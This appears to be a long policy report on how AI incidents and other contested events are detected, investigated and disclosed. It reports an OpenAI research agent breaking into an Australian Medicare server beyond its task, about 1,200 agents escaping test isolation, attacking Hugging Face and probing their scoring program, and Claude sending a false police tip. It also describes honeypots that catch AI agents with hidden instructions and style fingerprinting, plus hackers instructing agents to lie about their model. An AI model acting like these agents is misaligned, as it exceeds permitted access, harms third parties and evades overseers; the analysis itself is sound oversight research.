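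Exposed logs are still some of the best evidence outsiders get. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a hacker who copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the hacker's entire working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. The researchers could read the prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning without asking Anthropic or OpenAI for anything.

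Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had similar luck with a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent ran on a DeepSeek model. The agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the whole operation, including its own logs. The logs cover a session on 7 May 2026 in which the agent looked for weaknesses, gave up on one product and picked another without further instructions, but didn't break into anything. The confirmed successes, including data stolen from three organisations, came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. Unit 42 could say which attacks the AI had attempted and how they ended, whereas Anthropic's readers had to accept a single percentage for Claude's share of the work. The findings came out on 30 July, 84 days after the session, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

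This hacker was still within a provider's reach, because he used DeepSeek's model through the company's own online service. DeepSeek may have had logs, but it had no obvious reason to show them to American investigators. Before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, OpenAI had disabled an account that it believed belonged to the same hacker. OpenAI and Unit 42 each had part of the evidence and chose to combine it.

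### Catching AI hackers with decoys

Outsiders can set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that is deliberately easy to break into, and record what visitors do. This way they don't have to wait for hackers to make mistakes. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built one to look for AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe adapting a standard decoy for SSH, the usual system for logging in to a computer remotely. They placed it at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave it names that suggested sensitive government systems, and made sure search engines popular with hackers listed it.

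Nearly all visitors to such a machine are simple scripts. To find the AI agents, Reworr and Volkov hid instructions in the text the machine displays. One instruction is to enter a secret command containing the name of the first US president. A script can't understand the sentence and ignores it, but an AI agent may obey. A curious person might too, so the researchers also timed the replies. In their tests, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Timing alone wouldn't work, because most scripts are as fast as agents. The researchers count a visitor who follows the hidden instruction as a potential agent, and as a confirmed one if the reply is also fast.

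In about three months, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* logged 8,130,731 interactions and found eight potential agents. At least one of them was probably a person, because it often took more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, its dashboard listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents.

The 14 are attempts, not separate hackers, and they came from only seven addresses. Ten of the attempts came from three addresses, and none of those ten passed the timing test. In Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an early summary of the project, AI agents make up about 0.0001% of attacks, but that understates their share of attackers, because a single script can make more than 100,000 attempts. Reworr also wrote that the team had not yet measured the test's accuracy. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how likely such a rare detection is to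 be correct.

The rate stayed at about one potential agent per million interactions through 2025, while Anthropic saw hackers hand over more and more work to AI. Perhaps few hackers used agents for mass scanning, which a script does more cheaply, or the honeypot may have missed them. Reworr and Volkov set their time limit using agents built on GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons before it answers could easily take longer and look like a person. Targeted attacks are a bigger gap in the honeypot's coverage, as the researchers acknowledge. Hackers who pick 30 organisations by name, as GTG-1002 did, have no reason to visit a decoy.

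*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) also reports that hidden instructions have become unreliable against the most advanced models and reveal the trap. It proposes decoys that collect information as an ordinary part of the service. To obtain what look like valuable passwords, the agent has to state which model it runs on and write a few routine documents, such as a plan for a software change. If it gives no believable name, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models. In simulated attacks by 15 models, this combination identified the correct model at least 90% of the time on two decoys. Writing style alone identified it in about half the cases, compared with 7% for a random guess.

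Hackers can tell their agents to lie about which model they are. When Pasquini and colleagues tried this with six models, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method did just as badly, because it accepts any plausible name. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, but this is probably optimistic because the test covered only six models and one type of attack. The method needs no provider logs, so in principle it works on a downloaded model as well as on Claude. An investigator can use it to identify the model used in an attack, but not who was using the model.

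Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a different kind of decoy, which poses as an unprotected AI service. Hackers looking for free computing power sent their own AI sessions through it, including one group running five agents at once. Zenity sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its decoy lets an outsider record hackers' requests to the AI. Otherwise, only a provider could do that. The method works only on hackers who use other people's AI services, and someone running a model at home doesn't need to.

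## OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal and the duty to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a server belonging to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about public spending. Nobody had told it to attack anything, unlike in Anthropic's espionage case, where hackers told Claude whom to attack. The agency received its first notice of the break-in 83 days later, in an email from OpenAI, and the public heard two weeks after that. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on AI incidents would have required OpenAI to report it.

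### What the agent did

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions users might ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and it had trouble finding the figure.

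The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent discovered that it could use the service's public interface for requesting reports to run instructions on the server without an account or password. OpenAI says the agent then read system information and source code, still looking for the spending figure.

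OpenAI's description of what the agent took has changed. In its email to Services Australia on 10 September, the company's security team wrote that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The team had found no evidence that it accessed personal information or credentials, such as passwords and access keys. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the agent had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. This correction was important because an intruder can use stolen credentials to get back in. OpenAI has consistently said that it found no sign of access to anyone's medical records. Services Australia could check that claim against its own server logs, if it kept them.

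OpenAI's agents also reached other Australian sites, and some of those cases are less clear-cut. At the Victorian Department of Health, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to make accessible. In New South Wales, a model queried a public crime map using credentials that the map supplies to users' browsers, and received internal job logs as well as public data. By October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks misbehaving AI agents.

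The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Medicare breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. That can be true only if it excludes attacks that people ordered, since hackers had already used Claude against government agencies in 2025. OpenAI was still training and testing the model, so it was not yet deployed in the usual sense. But the agent was working on the live internet, and a body that monitored only released products would have had no reason to look for it.

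### Where the 97 days went

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | The agent breaks into the Medicare server | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its server | 88 |
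| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

The 84-day delay often given in news reports mixes two time zones, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

It seems nobody knew about the breach for more than half of the 97 days. Services Australia hadn't noticed it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which prompted OpenAI to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. That review uncovered the Medicare breach, which might never have come to light without the Hugging Face attack. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice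 about the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare server five weeks earlier, but the directorate didn't hear about it until September.

Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers monitor the systems they have released. Automated classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower classifiers examine whatever the first set flags, and periodic reviews of stored logs are used to find anything both have missed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through one of these log reviews. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, but those services were in regular use, so people could notice when something stopped working. The Medicare portal doesn't appear to have stopped working, so there was little for a person to notice.

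OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is less convincing because the account lacked detail. The email was five paragraphs long and was wrong about credentials. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister. Marles says Altman didn't mention the breach, though it isn't clear whether Altman knew about it.

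The government was mostly responsible for the last 14 days of delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email on a Friday afternoon, about 35 hours after it arrived, and began looking into the weakness on Monday. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency didn't ask for details until a week after it had confirmed the problem. The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which suggests a weakness that needs fixing, when the more urgent news was that an intruder had already got in. The agency's head of cybersecurity then passed it on to colleagues as a potential vulnerability.

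### Other agents that companies failed to catch in time

The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company meant to isolate from one another during a test of their hacking skills, found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Its security team stopped them, and four days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Hugging Face was a technology company facing hundreds of attackers at once, so it was much better placed to notice than an agency receiving odd requests from a single agent before dawn.

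Outsiders also learned much more about that attack. OpenAI's first account described a single system that had strayed while working on its test. Five weeks later, on 26 August, a technical report from OpenAI and an independent investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, replaced that account. The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages between the agents and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. An outside body can evidently investigate an incident like this within weeks if it can study what the agents wrote. No outside group appears to have published a comparable investigation of the Medicare breach.

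OpenAI has since disclosed a series of such incidents. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. Readers can look for patterns in a series that they couldn't find in one announcement, but OpenAI selected the cases and decided what counted as an incident. No one can calculate from these 19 cases how often its agents misbehave without also knowing how many runs the company examined and how reliably it would have spotted a problem.

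In a smaller case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found and reported this two months later. According to Fortune, the police had marked the tip as spam. A more believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The public can send tips through the site, so Claude didn't break into anything, and even a careful search of the police's server for signs of an intrusion would probably have found nothing.

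At a parliamentary hearing in Canberra on 6 October, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but only Anthropic can search those transcripts, and it was slow to find the Philadelphia tip, which is a reason to want someone else to check.

### Whether any law required a report

Laws on AI incidents mostly define them by the harm they cause, and the Medicare breach caused little. Under the EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, a "serious incident" must lead to one of four results:

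- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. It covers high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and providers report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. The article was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, after the breach but before OpenAI documented it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated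 products. Whatever the start date, the article would not have covered this breach, because the system was an unreleased research model, the server was in Australia and the model apparently disrupted nothing.

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) is a closer fit, because it applies to developers of the most advanced models and was already in force. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four types of incident, and the breach doesn't match any of them well.

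| Type of incident under SB 53 | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | No: the weights weren't involved |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | No: the law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
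| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Very unlikely: the agent got around the government's controls, and OpenAI hasn't described any deception |

The last type is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but it excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring that behaviour out. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying, since those agents escaped their isolation and tried to evade the program that scored them. OpenAI could reply that it was testing them for hacking, or that the escape didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A regulator could reasonably reject both arguments, the first because a test of hacking skill isn't a test of whether agents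 will deceive the people running it.

New York's RAISE Act wouldn't have required a report either. An earlier version covered incidents connected with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition of an incident. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

OpenAI therefore almost certainly had no duty under these laws to report the breach to anyone. Even if California's law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to Californian officials, not to the agency whose server the agent had entered.

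A deadline would also have had a limited effect, because these deadlines run from the day the company learns of the incident, not the day it happens. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A 24-hour limit would have brought the report forward by four weeks. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Having to report whatever it finds also gives a company a reason not to look very hard, so a reporting duty probably needs to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run.

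Perez points to another gap in American state laws on AI, which require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but don't give anyone the power to stop a system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Such a power would have been useless in the Medicare breach, because there was probably nothing left to stop by the time anyone knew about it.

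### What Australia has done since

The Albanese government ordered a rapid review on the day it disclosed the breach. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to examine which AI incidents companies should have to report, how serious an incident must be, and where the report should go. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that officials also ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems.

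On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The one on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this recommendation creates no duty and has no start date. Some headlines made the result sound more definite than it was, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

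Ministers promised more than the recommendation asked for. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they plan a dedicated regulator, which could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. They haven't said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. The laws may start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

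The most useful part of the recommendation is its scope, which includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" and doesn't mention harm. Misaligned behaviour means a system does something its developer didn't intend. A duty in those words would have covered the Medicare breach, and probably the Philadelphia tip if it had gone to an Australian police force. It might also cover thousands of trivial cases, because agents often do small things that nobody intended. The law will need a threshold that excludes those cases without requiring harm. It could require a report whenever an agent gains access to an outside party's system without permission.

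The review also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Hacking offences usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

Officials were judging their own response, so the review wasn't independent. The prime minister's department led it, together with the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and other agencies. The government hasn't published the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Marles says it "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders can't check this, and it is hard to reconcile with a server that carried out instructions from strangers. Senator Fatima Payman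 asked for the documents and the government tabled them, which is why the public knows in such detail about the unread email and the nine days before the prime minister's office heard of it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the October hearing, where the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI had already promised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. It has also restricted its research agents' network access, expanded its monitoring, and offered money for Australia's cyber defences.

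### Public registers of AI incidents

Where no law requires a report, the public record of AI incidents depends largely on volunteers, researchers and journalists. The three best-known registers are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news media for reports of harm. The other two also accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks its most active contributors to encourage more submissions. None of the three can demand a company's logs or question its staff, so they are limited to what their sources already know.

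Sidhu and colleagues show that the registers also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The Medicare breach fits this definition, but an entry doesn't establish that anything happened, because an allegation is enough. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, for example to health, property or human rights, or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a strict reading the breach might not qualify, unless running commands on someone else's server counts as harm to property. AIAAIC includes events that could have caused harm, but only once they become public, so the breach didn't count as an incident until 24 September.

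Someone who checked all three registers in August would therefore have found nothing about the Medicare breach, although OpenAI's security team had already documented it. Registers are more useful for studying patterns later, but researchers have to use them carefully. The AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, and none covers every entry. One scheme sorts incidents by technical cause and another by the harm done, so a researcher who wants to know how often agents break into computers may have to read the entries one by one.

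In older high-risk fields, safety bodies routinely collect reports of near misses because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Such a system would be meant to record events like the Medicare breach, since Albanese called its direct effects minor but worried about what a similar agent might do elsewhere.

Even a complete register would need a rule for counting incidents. OpenAI's agents reached six Australian government sites, some by breaking in or using an exposed key and others through public tools. A register could reasonably list six incidents, one for each site, or just one, because a single company's training process led to all of them. A researcher comparing two registers with different rules might mistake the difference in counting for a sixfold rise in rogue agents.

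## Speed and credibility compared across the cases

In the eight cases, the public waited between four days and about three and a half years for a first finding. The numbers in brackets are days since the event. The row for North Korea covers the missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024, because private researchers and UN experts both investigated where it came from.

| Case | Event | Detection | First public finding | Official finding |
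|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya | March to June 2020 | Attacks: unknown. Weapon: 27 May 2020 | March 2021 (about 275 to 346) | The same report |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | 6 July 2026 | Same day | 24 August 2026 (49) | None from an independent body |
| North Korean missile in Kharkiv | January 2024 | By 11 January 2024 | January 2024 (under 31) | End of April 2024 (roughly 110 to 120) |
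| Chemical attack in Douma | 7 April 2018 | Within hours | 11 April 2018 (4) | Facts: 1 March 2019 (328). Attribution: 27 January 2023 (1,756) |
| Grok's sexualised images | From 31 December 2025 | Same day | 5 January 2026 (5) | None by 3 December 2026 (337) |
| Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud | From early 2022 | Unknown | 6 August 2025 (about 1,300) | None from a court or government |
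| Espionage with Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 (unknown; about 60 after detection) | None |
| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 (54) | 24 September 2026 (97) | The same announcement |

The quality of the evidence varied as much as the speed.

| Case | Main evidence | Access refused or withheld | Standard of proof | Who controlled the evidence | What followed |
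|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Unidentified sources | Turkey answered few questions | "Highest achievable" | Turkey, the manufacturer and Tripoli's forces | A debate in the press |
| Zaporizhzhia | Wreckage and code | Outsiders haven't seen the code | Unknown | Ukraine | The UN's human rights chief called for a ban |
| Kharkiv | Wreckage | None known | Unknown | Ukraine | The UN panel closed within days |
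| Douma | Videos, samples and witnesses | The site for two weeks, then the cylinders | Reasonable grounds to believe | Syria and Russia held the site, the OPCW the samples | Evidence went to a body that prepares prosecutions |
| Grok | Public posts | Private images and internal data | None stated by the researchers | X, except for public posts | X restricted Grok; regulators opened inquiries |
| Microsoft's cloud | Leaks, insiders and business records | The stored files and military logs | Unknown | Microsoft and the Israeli military | Microsoft cut off some services |
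| Claude | The provider's logs | The logs and technical indicators | "High confidence" in the attribution | Anthropic | Anthropic banned accounts; Congress held a hearing |
| Medicare | The provider's logs | The full government review | Unknown | OpenAI and Services Australia | The government promised a regulator |

### How the type of evidence affected the delay

Investigators were fastest when the evidence was public. Bellingcat needed four days for Douma, and AI Forensics published its count of Grok's images five days into the surge. But public evidence helps only if someone looks at it. In May 2025, 404 Media described Grok undressing women, but nobody seems to have counted the images until the surge seven months later. The UN's claim about the Kargu-2 was public for more than two months before the press noticed it.

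Findings based on wreckage took weeks to appear. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on the AI-guided Molniya three days before the fatal strike, but it took another seven weeks for the public to learn that one of these drones had killed three people. In Kharkiv, private researchers identified the missile within the month, while the UN's experts took nearly four months. In both cases, Ukraine held the wreckage and wanted the world to know about it. A Kargu-2 had turned up in Libya by May 2020, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of its software.

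Companies mostly chose when to disclose what was in their logs. Anthropic published about two months after it noticed the hackers, and OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days after documenting the breach. They had less choice when someone else held part of the evidence. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face stopped them, and Microsoft confirmed part of the phone call story 50 days after reporters published details from its leaked documents.

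Formal attribution took almost five years for the Douma attack but less than seven months for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW blamed on Syria. That inquiry already had staff and a mandate to name the attacker. Russia's vetoes ended it five months before the Douma attack, so the OPCW had to build a new team.

Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of the type of evidence from the effect of its owner's willingness to share it. If Russia had recovered a Ukrainian drone and wanted to hide what it found, the wreckage could have stayed secret for years.

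Governments and companies often acted without waiting for an official finding. X restricted Grok within days. On 7 September 2026, two weeks after the New York Times article on Zaporizhzhia, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, according to Agence France-Presse (2026). Türk was responding to reports of autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine. No independent body appears to have verified those reports.

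### Which delays improved the findings

In Zaporizhzhia, the delay led to better proof. According to Kramer, air defence commanders first guessed that the drones were autonomous because they carried Nvidia computers and had no antennas, and further investigation confirmed this. The investigation included examining the code, which is the best evidence in the case. With Grok, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate came 17 days after the first count and used a random sample, which the first count didn't have.

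The Douma delay was partly useful. The final investigation took nearly two years and produced the new chemical analysis, the tests with a replica cylinder and a detailed answer to Ian Henderson, the inspector who thought someone had placed the cylinders by hand. But about 22 months, nearly two-fifths of the total delay, passed between the fact-finding report and the start of that investigation. Nothing in the final report required that gap. The gap also did harm, because Henderson's assessment leaked in May 2019 and the OPCW didn't answer it in detail until 2023.

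Most of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's delay came from the reporting schedule, so it brought readers no visible benefit. Translation took little time. The UN saved some work by circulating the annexes only in the original language and without formal editing, but the panel had moved many details into the annexes because of a word limit. People who read the report in translation therefore got the conclusions without much of the supporting evidence.

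Secrecy can add far more time than translation. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) records that the resolution on North Korea that Russia vetoed in March 2024 was already a compromise. It would have made the panel's midterm report confidential and set 14 February 2025 as the deadline for the final one. If it had passed, the public might have waited until 2025 to read about a violation that the panel discovered in May 2024. The veto caused a longer gap of 394 days between the end of the panel and the first report by its replacement, the MSMT. Disputes over appointments have delayed other panels, including the one on the Central African Republic, which was still waiting for its experts five months after the Council renewed it.

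It is harder to tell whether a company is being reluctant or careful. Anthropic investigated for ten days and published about seven weeks later. It may have needed some of that time to warn victims, but outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI's extra weeks of investigation did little to improve accuracy, since its email to Services Australia was wrong about the stolen credentials. Neither reluctance nor care explains the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, when apparently nobody knew there was anything to investigate.

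### Events that never came to light

All eight cases came to light, so the table makes delays look shorter than they are. A table drawn up in early December could include an event from June 2026 only if it surfaced within about six months. Slower cases from the same month are missing, and nobody knows how many there are. A list of autonomous attacks compiled in May 2026 would have left out Ukraine's test near Chasiv Yar, which surfaced that June, about two years after it took place, according to Small Wars Journal.

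The table also can't show what share of events investigators detect. Eight known cases are compatible with a total of ten or ten thousand.

Luck strongly affected which events surfaced. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because other agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Russia had left the Molniya's computer unencrypted. People with something to hide also learn what investigators can see. The Libya panel found that ships delivering arms stopped unloading during the 90 minutes of daylight each day when commercial satellites could photograph them, or unloaded only at night, so the ships it caught were probably less careful than the ones it missed.

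The number of recorded cases can fall because monitoring has stopped. AsiaOne reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered without UN oversight, helped by a shipping network running through China and Russia. But a researcher who counted violations in the UN panel's reports would have seen them stop in 2024.

### How far to trust a rare alarm

When a monitoring body checks many cases for something rare, most of its alarms may be false even if its methods are good. In an invented example, one in every 1,000 cases is a true event, and a source detects 90% of true events but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases.

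Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are true events and 99,900 are not. The source correctly flags 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right.

Suppose a second source of the same quality checks those 1,089 alarms. If it is fully independent, meaning that the first source's mistakes don't make the second any more likely to be wrong, it confirms 90% of the 90 true alarms and 1% of the 999 false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about ten false ones, so about 89% of the confirmed alarms are right.

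| | True events | Other cases | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | |
| The first source raises an alarm | 90 | 999 | 90 / 1,089 = 8% |
| An independent second source agrees | 81 | 10 | 81 / 91 = 89% |
| The second source relies on the same leak | 90 | 999 | 90 / 1,089 = 8% |

Requiring two sources means missing 19 of the 100 true events, compared with ten using the first source alone. A probability of 89% satisfies the balance of probabilities, but a body that published every finding at that level would be wrong about one time in nine.

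If both sources rely on the same leaked document, the second adds nothing. It repeats everything the first got right or wrong, so it confirms all 1,089 alarms, of which only 8% are true. Many pairs of sources are only partly independent. If the second source repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, it confirms 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the alarms it confirms are true.

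Reports that appear independent often share a source. Several media reports used a leaked document to suggest that a Sudanese paramilitary group had been in Libya more recently than the UN panel had found. The panel dismissed the reports as inaccurate or fabricated, regardless of how many outlets repeated the claim. The OECD bases its classification of the Zaporizhzhia strike on what "the article explicitly states", so its entry isn't a second source for anything in that article. The MSMT acknowledges that it can't verify every media report it cites, but says that the material it used "corroborates the MSMT's understanding" and gives it high confidence. If an official from a member government was the source of a news story, the MSMT may be counting the same intelligence twice.

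The Libya panel used a sensible version of the two-source rule for ships. It listed warning signs and treated a ship as suspicious only if it showed several; the Bana showed ten. But warning signs can share a cause too. A captain smuggling cigarettes might also switch off the tracking signal and declare a false destination, so those two signs together are weaker evidence of an arms delivery than they seem.

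The problem is worst for automated screening. Palisade Research's decoy server, built to detect hackers' AI agents, found about one potential agent per million interactions. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would have produced about 10,000 false alarms for each potential agent. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had a much easier starting point, because they knew a drone had exploded and only had to choose between a few explanations of how it was guided.

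### How findings lose credibility

Investigators who worked quickly didn't necessarily lose credibility. Bellingcat published after four days, but it claimed only that at least 34 people had died, and the OPCW later named 43. The UN panel in Libya took most of a year and made a bolder claim with less support.

The panel gave so little evidence for its claim about autonomous attacks that nobody has been able to confirm or refute it, and careful readers had to add the qualifications themselves. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article drew attention to the passage, wrote about what it would mean "if anyone was killed" (quoted in KPBS, 2021).

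Other findings are open to doubt because the investigator had an interest in the result. Ukraine examined a Russian weapon, Anthropic investigated misuse of its own product, and the OPCW reviewed a case in which critics had accused it of a cover-up. An interest is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't make the finding false. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are also more believable. Microsoft's admission in September 2025 that parts of the Guardian's story were right therefore deserves more trust than its statement in May that it had found nothing. Nvidia's confirmation that its computer was in the Russian drones is more believable for the same reason.

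Leaving out the accused party's answer is an avoidable mistake. The Libya panel's passage on the Kargu-2 and Anthropic's espionage report both omit it, but the MSMT gave governments a chance to respond to its report on overseas workers. Accused governments usually deny everything, but a denial can still contain useful information. When the Israeli military rejected the claims about Lavender, it confirmed that a database existed.

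None of this stops a government that objects to the investigation itself from rejecting the findings. North Korea took five days to reject the MSMT's report on overseas workers, calling the inquiry unlawful interference, according to Hou. In October 2026, after the United States, Australia and the European Union announced new sanctions, North Korea dismissed the coalition's statement of support as a "strategic failure", The Korea Times reported.

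An objection is more useful if it identifies evidence that could be wrong. Henderson did this in the Douma case, and the OPCW could answer with its own calculations. Russia's complaint about the North Korea panel was also partly about evidence. According to the United Nations, Russia's representative accused the panel of "analysing newspaper headlines and assessing poor-quality photos". That would have been a fair criticism of some of the material behind the Libya panel's account of the war, but it did not fit the North Korea panel's work on the Kharkiv missile, for which three experts travelled to Ukraine the following month.

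Russia objected mainly to the sanctions. South Korea's representative said that Russia had demanded a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime in return for renewing the panel, and compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". CSIS's *Russia’s Veto* (2024) describes the veto as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine the sanctions. If so, better photographs would probably not have changed Russia's vote.

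## The design of an effective monitoring body

Few of the bodies that assess AI today investigate particular events. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026). It released its first report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel can warn governments that AI agents sometimes break their instructions, but its job doesn't include investigating incidents, such as finding out whose agent broke into a ministry. It judged that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic" and that most countries can't inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on.

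Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The panel therefore needs only a reasoned suspicion to bring a case to a regulator with legal powers. But the Commission decides whether to act, and the Act doesn't cover military systems.

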